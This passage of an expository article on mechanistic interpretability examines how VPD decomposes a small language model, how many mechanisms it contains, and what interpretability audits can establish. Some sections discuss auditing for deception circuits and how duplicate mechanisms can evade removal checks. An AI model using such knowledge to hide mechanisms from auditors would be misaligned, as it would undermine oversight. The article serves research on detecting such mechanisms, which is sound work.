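Trained models also have partial copies. VPD's language model has two key subcomponents that help detect phrases such as "it is". One responds to "it", and the other mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". They do much the same job on "it is", but only the second helps on "there is", and only the first detects the "it" in "make it probable". Bushnaq and colleagues describe the two as overlapping but somewhat specialised. They count as one mechanism in an algorithm with a single step for detecting such phrases, and as two in an algorithm with separate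 steps for "it" and "there", but then the overlap has to be explained.

### A fact, several levels, or a tool?

Realists hold that a trained network has certain mechanisms whether or not anyone finds them, so when two divisions conflict, at least one is wrong. The clearest case is *Circuits in Superposition*, which builds T circuits into a network's weights, so a decomposition can fail to find them. Nobody puts circuits into a trained network by hand, but successful predictions give realism some support there too. For instance, Vigouroux and Sharkey correctly predicted the effect of swapping the write directions of the numpy and pandas subcomponents.

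A realist can answer Méloux and colleagues that their tests were too easy to pass. The identity matrix is a harder case, because no further fact about the network favours one pair of perpendicular directions over another. Here the realist has to say that the true mechanism is the whole matrix and its pieces are only a way of writing it down. That is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that every piece a method returns is either right or wrong. The VPD paper doesn't commit to realism. It starts without strong assumptions about what a mechanism is, and a footnote leaves open whether real networks have true mechanisms at all.

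Pluralists think a network can have more than one correct division into mechanisms. Our XOR network computes an OR and an AND, and it also computes XOR, just as a car has both an engine and pistons. In the tradition of Machamer, Darden and Craver, a mechanism is always the mechanism for some behaviour, so the correct division can depend on the behaviour. The query subcomponent that is always on can then belong to both the mechanism for attending to recent tokens and the mechanism for finding boundaries.

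But pluralism doesn't resolve every conflict. Méloux and colleagues kept the behaviour and the kind of simplification fixed, and still found incompatible accounts. They suggest a comparison with classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. Rival accounts of a network, however, can often be tested against each other, because we can see and change every weight. If one circuit includes a connection that another leaves out, we can remove that connection from the full network under many different conditions and see when it matters. Some accounts will fail such tests, and those that pass them all may differ only in how they describe the network.

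Instrumentalists judge a division by what it lets us do. Méloux and colleagues mention a recent dispute about interventions found by a search. Critics argued that these interventions may work by activating normally dormant pathways, and so misdescribe the network. Defenders of the method replied, among other things, that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. On the instrumentalist view, both sides can be right, since an intervention can change behaviour without showing how that behaviour normally arises.

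The difficulty for instrumentalists is that success at one use may not carry over to another. With the maps that Sutter and colleagues trained, someone could make a random network follow the name-order algorithm perfectly, although the network had never learned anything about names. Those maps are good for controlling the network but useless for finding out what it does by itself.

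## How many mechanisms does a network contain?

The small examples gave conflicting counts. The identity matrix inside the pentagon network is two mechanisms if we count rank-one pieces, and one if we group pieces that the network needs together. The pentagon's own matrix W divides into either two or five pieces, and the ping-pong model into either eight or 64. We knew every weight in these networks, so the disagreement was only about what to count. A count for a language model also depends on the definition, and on several practical settings.

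### A count for one language model

Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD 38,912 subcomponents for their four-layer model, divided equally among the layers. At the end of training, 9,972 were alive, meaning that each had an average causal importance above one millionth across all tokens. The model needed about 205 of them at each token.

| Layer | Available | Alive | Needed per token | Share of alive needed per token |
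|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

All four layers have the same number of weights, but the first has over four times as many alive subcomponents as the second, so the count is not a fixed share of the weights or of the available subcomponents. The layers also rank differently when we count only the subcomponents the model needs at an average token. The fourth layer has slightly fewer alive subcomponents than the first, but the model needs twice as many from the fourth layer at an average token.

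The threshold accounts for both how often and how much the model needs a subcomponent. A subcomponent passes if its importance is 1 on two tokens in a million, or 0.02 on one token in 10,000.

The alive subcomponents also don't add up to the model's weights. The second layer's query matrix, for example, has only 15 of them. It is 768 × 768, and trained matrices of this kind usually have a rank far above 15, so 15 rank-one pieces can't sum to it. The rest of the matrix must be in the 497 subcomponents that don't count as alive and in the leftover term, which VPD keeps small. By VPD's standard the model hardly ever needs this remainder, but anyone who thinks every weight belongs to some mechanism would have to count it.

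### The same number with more room

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether VPD uses more subcomponents when more are available. They ran it with half, twice and four times the usual number, from 19,456 to 155,648. For this test, they counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once per million tokens. About 6,500 to 7,000 were alive in every run. In contrast, when transcoders were enlarged from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, the number in use grew almost in proportion.

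VPD's accuracy and the number of subcomponents it needed per token also stayed about the same. The researchers report the same pattern in toy models and in a smaller language model trained on simple stories.

However, 6,500 to 7,000 is well below 9,972, even though the run at the usual size is the one that gave 9,972. The thresholds differ, but that should make the second count larger. Importance can't exceed 1, so a subcomponent whose importance averages more than one in a million must have nonzero importance on more than one token in a million. All 9,972 should therefore pass the second threshold too.

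The two published totals for this decomposition differ by about a third, and the reason is unclear. The second count may have ignored importances below some cutoff, such as the 0.1 that Bushnaq and colleagues use when collecting examples for labelling subcomponents. Or it may have covered only the MLP matrices, because the transcoders replace only MLP layers. Leaving out attention would remove 386 of the 848 alive subcomponents in the second layer.

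Splitting a piece into copies that the model always needs together raises the penalty, and replacing it with many narrow pieces fails the removal test, as the ring of five did. VPD therefore cannot use extra room to lower its loss in either of these ways, which explains why the count stays steady.

A steady count is an advantage over transcoders, but it can still be wrong. If the weekday detector is really one mechanism, the frequency penalty splits it into five whether there is room for ten pieces or ten thousand.

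### Do different runs find the same pieces?

Two runs could also produce the same number of pieces but different pieces. To check for splitting more directly, Bushnaq and colleagues compared write directions between runs of different sizes, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of features had more than one match in the larger one. In the half-size VPD run, only 2.7% of subcomponents had more than one match in the run with four times the usual number.

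The low figure for VPD is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of its subcomponents may not have had a single match. Bushnaq and colleagues also compared runs that differed only in random seed. For each piece in one run, they found the most similar piece in another, then averaged these similarities. The average for VPD's write directions was 0.48, below the cutoff for a match.

| What they compared | Average best similarity | Same comparison before training |
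|---|---|---|
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| VPD, groups of subcomponents | 0.32 | not given |
| Transcoders, trained layer by layer | 0.81 | not given |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the model's final output | 0.44 | not given |

Different runs of VPD agree far more than they would by chance, but they don't produce identical sets of subcomponents. Whole subcomponents are less similar across runs than their read and write directions are, because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of those directions. If each direction has a similarity of 0.5, for example, the subcomponents have a similarity of 0.25.

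If the runs had merely split the same larger matrices along different axes, their groups should still match. The groups scored only 0.32, which gives this explanation little support. The low score doesn't rule it out, though, because the researchers say they did not tune the grouping carefully, and the two runs may have grouped similar pieces differently.

Transcoders trained in the usual way learn similar features from one seed to the next, but the number of features depends on the length of the list. VPD's pieces change with the seed, but their number barely depends on the length of the list. So neither kind of stability implies the other, and a method would need both before its count could be treated as a property of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has only one right decomposition and think it may have a whole space of equally good ones. They care more about mechanistic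 faithfulness than about agreement between seeds.

### Choices that change the total

Even with one method and one seed, someone has to make several choices before there is a number to report.

| Choice | For the count of 9,972 | With another choice |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one mechanism | A rank-one subcomponent | Groups give anything from 9,972 down to 1, depending on α |
| Threshold | Average importance above one in a million | At most 2,050 if the model must need the piece on a tenth of tokens |
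| Data | The Pile, a large and varied collection of text | 77 for two short Python prompts |
| Penalty on frequent use | Half the weight of the penalty on each use | A lower weight tends to give fewer, more mixed pieces |
| Matrices included | The 24 in the attention and MLP layers | Up to 50,277 more with the token embeddings |

Grouping changes the count even within one prediction. The 158 subcomponents that close the bracket in "<u, v" include three from the group for opening angle brackets and two from a group of four that also responds to curly braces, opening quotation marks and the start of links. If we count groups, these five subcomponents become two mechanisms. A total for the whole model would depend on α, and grouping could lower it partly by merging rare, unrelated subcomponents.

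The figure of 2,050 for the threshold is an upper limit. The model needs 205 subcomponents at an average token, so no more than 205 ÷ 0.1 can be in use on at least a tenth of all tokens. Smaller changes to the threshold may matter much less. Bushnaq and colleagues say that average importance usually drops sharply between the subcomponents in use and the rest. If it does so in this model too, any threshold within the gap gives nearly the same count. They find it much harder to choose a cutoff when they count the tokens on which a subcomponent fires at all, because many of the smallest activations are meaningless.

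How low to set the threshold also depends on what we are looking for. One commenter on the post where Bushnaq and colleagues announced VPD on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, guessed that the most important circuits are useful on many tokens. The commenter suggested that even circuits for a character who is deceiving others and trying not to get caught are probably active on something like one token in 10,000 during pretraining, not one in 10 million. If that is right, a threshold of one in a million would include them. But this is a guess, and we can't check it with a count that leaves out the rarer pieces.

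Changing the data can change the count even when the model stays the same. Suppose the model fully needs some subcomponent on 1% of Welsh tokens and nowhere else. If one token in 20,000 is Welsh, the subcomponent's average importance is 0.5 in a million, and it doesn't count as alive. If one token in 5,000 is Welsh, the average is two in a million and it does. The 77 subcomponents that Vigouroux and Sharkey found are an extreme case of the same thing, since their data consisted of two prompts. (Their catch-all piece also makes the method different from VPD.)

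The penalties are harder to set, because a change in the count can come from the training and not from the network. For example, SPD split the output matrix too finely when the penalty on importance was too strong. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that this splitting largely disappeared when they stopped masks from falling slightly below zero. SPD had allowed such masks, which made training unstable, and VPD doesn't. The count therefore depended largely on a flaw in the training, and less than it had seemed on how much we value sparsity.

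The choice of which matrices to decompose could affect the count most. The 24 decomposed matrices contain less than half of the model's weights. Nearly all the rest are in the embedding matrix, which stores a vector of 768 numbers for each of 50,277 tokens. The simplest way to divide this matrix is the way we first divided the pentagon's, into one rank-one piece per input. When the model reads a token, it needs only that token's piece, so the others can be removed in any combination without changing how it reads the token. This would give 50,277 pieces, five times as many as VPD found in the rest of the model, though some tokens are probably too rare to pass the threshold. A definition based only on rank and removal gives no grounds for excluding these pieces, even though the vector for " crown" is more like an entry in a dictionary than a step in a computation.

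The theoretical limits on how many computations fit into a layer can't narrow this range, because for this model they are far above any of the counts here.

Comparing counts is safer than relying on any single count, provided the settings are the same. The four layers had the same threshold, data, penalties and number of available subcomponents, so the gap between 3,709 and 848 probably reflects some difference between the first two layers. We can rarely compare totals from different studies this way. Cao and colleagues reported 442,368 components for GPT-2 small, which is exactly 6,144 per matrix. Because the total divides so evenly, it looks like the number of subcomponents they made available, and comparing it with 9,972 wouldn't tell us which model has more mechanisms.

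## What does an audit need the definition to settle?

A disputed total does no harm if nobody relies on it. It matters when someone goes through a network's mechanisms one by one to establish something about the network, such as that no part of it does a certain thing, or that a certain part is gone. Let us call any claim reached this way an audit. Audits can make three kinds of claim, which need different things from a definition:

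| Claim | What the definition has to supply |
|---|---|
| This mechanism is present | A test that separates real parts from invented ones |
| This edit changes only this mechanism | A boundary between the mechanism and the rest of the network |
| No other mechanism of this kind exists | A complete list, and so a settled unit |

The easiest claim to support is that something is present in the weights. When Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped two write directions, the model swapped "np" and "pd", which is good evidence that something in the weights links "numpy" to "np". People can accept that it is there even if they disagree about whether it is one mechanism or half of one.

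A claim about an edit requires more agreement about what counts as one mechanism. Suppose we edit the query subcomponent that directs attention to both recent tokens and punctuation. We have changed one mechanism if we group the network's pieces by the inputs that need them, but two if we group them by steps in an algorithm. We can avoid part of this dispute by measuring the edit's other effects on the model's output, but only on the inputs we test.

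Claims that a network lacks a mechanism depend most on the definition. Suppose we want to know whether any mechanism in the pentagon's matrix W handles only input 2. One does in the division into five pieces, but none does in the division into two, where one piece reads all five inputs and the other reads four. Both divisions are complete, since the pieces in each sum exactly to W. A claim that someone has removed a mechanism is also partly a claim of absence, because it implies that nothing left in the network does the same job.

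### One edited subcomponent against trained adapters

The emoticon edit is the only hand edit that Bushnaq and colleagues report. The matrix they edited has six subcomponents that respond to the start of an emoticon, and they gave one of them a new write direction:

W′ = W − (u + αû)vᵀ.

û is the unit-length direction that makes the model predict "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent's reading, v·x, is negative on emoticons. If v·x is −2 and α is 3, the edit removes the subcomponent's original output and adds 6û.

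For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank matrices fitted by ordinary training and added to an existing weight matrix. The adapters changed the same matrix and were trained on either 10 or 947 examples, each an emoticon's first character with the 20 tokens on either side. The training objective rewarded predicting "o" after that character and penalised changes to the predictions on the other tokens.

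The researchers then measured side effects in two places and compared them at similar probabilities of "o":

| Adapter trained on | On the 20 tokens either side | On all other text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | Adapter better than the hand edit | Adapter no better than the hand edit |
| 947 examples | Adapter better | Adapter better |

The hand edit was competitive only with an adapter trained on very little data, and only far from the emoticons, in text the adapter's training had not covered. Nobody collected examples for the edit, but it had the advantage of a decomposition already trained on about 13 billion tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example "cherry picked" and think better editing techniques would close some of the gap. Their technique ignored the layer between the edited matrix and the output, which may have caused some of the side effects.

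The edit is decent evidence that the subcomponent is present and reads what they thought it reads. It is much weaker evidence that the edit removed a mechanism, because the other five emoticon subcomponents are still in the matrix. If all six form one mechanism, the edit overrode that mechanism without removing it.

### Suppressing German with one number

A later experiment, from 2026, used the same decomposition of the same model to destroy its German while preserving its English. It measured loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Giving every one of the model's 50,277 tokens equal probability results in a loss of 10.83, so the experiment aimed for a German loss of about that.

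The experiment left every read and write direction alone and trained only scale factors, the numbers by which chosen subcomponents are multiplied. It began with the 16 subcomponents that ranked highest for German. Most of their automatic labels concerned foreign text in general, and only one mentioned German alone. Training the scale factor of that one subcomponent, a single number, brought German to chance after about four tokens of German training text, with English loss rising by less than 0.1. Adapters on all 24 matrices needed 32 tokens to do as well. (As with the emoticons, the small budget leaves out the German text that went into the decomposition and its labels.)

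The training instructions protected English but mistakenly left out other languages, and the omission turned out to be useful. The adapters often ruined French, Spanish and Italian along with German. The single scale factor left French and Spanish almost untouched but damaged Italian, and the texts on which the subcomponent is active suggested that it responds to Italian as well as German. An auditor who trusted the label would have wrongly claimed that the edit affected only German. As with the ping-pong model, the question is whether the subcomponent is one mechanism for two languages or two mechanisms in one subcomponent.

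Setting the scale factor to zero would have removed the subcomponent, but the better solution made the factor negative, so the subcomponent now pushes predictions the wrong way on German text. Chance-level performance on German therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the rest of what it uses for German. Anyone could restore the old model by setting the factor back to 1.

This was an exploratory study of one language in a very weak model, and nobody has compared its edit with one based on activation features. Still, the fact that the edit spared French and Spanish is better evidence for the decomposition than the emoticon edit is, because no one had asked for that result.

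### Looking for one behaviour without a full list

An audit of only one behaviour may not seem to need a full list. Vigouroux and Sharkey applied their targeted method, with its catch-all pieces, to CSS, a language that controls how web pages look. They found 1,638 subcomponents using about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition took. A model made of these alone predicted CSS roughly as the original did and failed on every other language they tried.

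But they couldn't remove only the model's ability to predict CSS by deleting all 1,638 subcomponents, because many of them are also used on other text. They had to search for ones that rarely matter elsewhere, such as one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Deleting these individually made CSS predictions worse and left predictions for other languages unchanged. So the subcomponents that are enough for a behaviour are not the same as the ones we can delete without affecting anything else, and auditors have to state which they mean.

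More seriously, the method can miss backups. If two mechanisms do the same job, it may list only one and leave the other in the catch-all, where nobody examines it. Someone who deletes the listed mechanism may then think a fact is gone when the model still has a second copy.

Vigouroux and Sharkey devised a rough test for this. They delete a subcomponent from the full model and, separately, from a reduced model containing only the listed subcomponents. If the deletion changes the reduced model's output a lot (say, a KL divergence of 0.5) but hardly changes the full model's (0.05), something outside the list must be compensating for the deleted subcomponent.

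To check the test, they trained a toy transformer to copy a number and switched off one of its two attention layers at random during training, which forced each layer to learn the whole task. The decomposition missed many of the duplicate mechanisms, and the test detected them. The test found no sign of missing pieces on the numpy and pandas prompts, but it found preliminary evidence of some on CSS. It works only for a small fraction of subcomponents, so passing it only weakly supports a claim of removal. The same problem is also unsolved for full decompositions.

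Narrow data can also hide distinctions between mechanisms. The decomposition from the two Python prompts gave 77 subcomponents, but the same prompts activate 1,708 in the full decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that pieces that are always active together at constant strength can merge into one. If a narrow set of inputs always uses two mechanisms together, an auditor needs inputs that use one without the other to tell them apart, and finding those inputs takes some idea of what the mechanisms are.

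### What the full list leaves out

We can also measure how much of the model a full decomposition reproduces. Bushnaq and colleagues use *pretraining compute recovered*. They find the point in the original model's training at which its loss matched the decomposed model's, and report the share of total training compute used by then. A score of 25% means that the decomposed model predicts text only as well as the original did a quarter of the way through training.

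| What remains switched on | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover terms | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| The same, under random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

These percentages look worse than the losses because training improves a model quickly at first and then very slowly. By the end, a rise of 0.01 in loss cancels the benefit of nearly 18% of the training computation. Random masks, which raise the loss by 0.13, lower the typical probability of the correct token by about 12%. Bushnaq and colleagues found only one published figure to compare with these percentages, 10% for replacing a single layer of OpenAI's GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features. The comparison favors VPD more than the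 figures suggest, because VPD replaced every layer, but it assumes that both models were trained about equally efficiently.

An auditor who says "the model has no such mechanism" depends first on the 82% figure. That figure concerns the list as a whole, because the only things missing are the leftover terms that belong to no subcomponent. An auditor who says "the model isn't using this mechanism here" depends on the much lower figures, from 8% to 27%, which concern the importance scores. Under masking, the missing parts are usually on the list, but VPD has marked them as unused on inputs where they do contribute something.

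Even 82% is weak evidence that a mechanism is absent. Suppose a behaviour matters on one token in 10,000, and losing it would raise the loss on each of those tokens by 5. The average loss would rise by only 0.0005, a twentieth of the gap between 2.71 and 2.72, so the whole mechanism could be in the leftover terms and we couldn't tell from the average. It probably isn't, because the gap is more likely to consist of small errors spread over many tokens. Measuring the loss on text that shows the behaviour would be a far better check, if the auditor has such text.

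### How sparse are the mechanisms that matter?

Some readers doubt that VPD can find the most dangerous mechanisms. One commenter on the announcement by Bushnaq and colleagues noted that the method looks for components that matter on only a small share of tokens. The commenter guessed that deception circuits might be active on one token in 10,000 during pretraining, but that if they were behind dangerous deception in a finished product, they would be active much more often after the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. The commenter added that "things don't seem very sparse in Transformers", but would not have been surprised if small Transformers had satisfying sparse explanations anyway.

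One of the VPD researchers replied that the method can find components that matter almost everywhere, such as the query and key that direct attention to the previous token. The researcher conceded that if a layer had many circuits that were all in use on every token, VPD would have trouble separating them. Circuits that are merely common should be easier to separate. In theory, VPD should separate any two circuits that aren't perfectly correlated, because doing so lowers its training loss, but the researcher didn't know whether it would in practice.

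The example shows that the method can detect at least one frequent mechanism. It is less reassuring about deception, because attending to the previous token is a single simple behaviour, and the commenter had in mind circuits that run alongside many others. No one has tested the guess about further training, because the decomposed model was trained only to predict text.

A mechanism that is too rare in the data falls below the threshold for being alive, and one used throughout the data may merge with others. An auditor looking for deception would therefore want many examples of it and many similar texts without it.

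### Training networks with separate parts

Another approach is to avoid decomposition by training a network whose parts are already separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step they zeroed all but the largest entries in every matrix, and they kept fewer entries as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

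This does much to settle the unit. We could rotate the pentagon's pieces because the new pieces summed to the same matrix as the old ones. In a weight-sparse network, rotating the axes would fill in the zeros, so the network's own neurons and weights are the natural pieces. The list of pieces is also complete, because the remaining weights are zero. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* says the approach's big advantage is the certainty that interactions are sparse, with no interference weights.

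Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. In a sparse model, these circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary (dense) model with the same overall loss. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The first neuron determines where an attention head attends, and the second determines what it copies. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its components and the rest of the network.

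A circuit for closing nested lists measures depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all earlier text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause errors. As predicted, the full model failed on new inputs with long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

For each task, the researchers set everything outside the circuit to its average activation and found that the circuit still worked. When they removed only the circuit, the model did badly. The first test checks one combination of removals, as did the test that six subcomponents passed for the princess sentence, so these circuits may also leave out part of the computation. The second test is more convincing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that averaging is an imperfect test, and that on harder tasks concepts are still spread across several neurons that also have other functions.

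A complete list isn't necessarily readable, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) when they tried to label single weights. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for where the removal mattered, and tested the rule on new text. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes 80% of the increase in loss, and restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply undoes 10%, the rule scores 0.8, the lower of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1. A weight passed if its rule reliably scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of all positions.

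| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but an auditor who went through the OpenAI model weight by weight would have no reliable label for 85% of the sampled weights. The existing labels describe when a weight matters, not what it does. Many of the unlabeled weights have almost no effect on the average loss, but about three quarters of the weights with large effects also lack a reliable label. Audits are also likely to be about something larger than a single weight. Closing a string takes nine weights, so the auditor would still have to decide which weights make up one mechanism.

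The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of the same ability, and they don't expect sparse models to reach the level of the leading models. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's (2025) forum post announcing the work, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, asked how the approach could scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

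One possible answer is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between them. Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar trial on colons at the end of lines of code had a weaker effect. They suggest training such pairs only on narrow, important kinds of text, such as deception or refusals, for use in safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe to use). This would help most with claims that a mechanism is present. Not finding a mechanism in the sparse model wouldn't establish that the dense model lacks it, because the sparse model is a substitute for the dense one, as a transcoder is for a layer.
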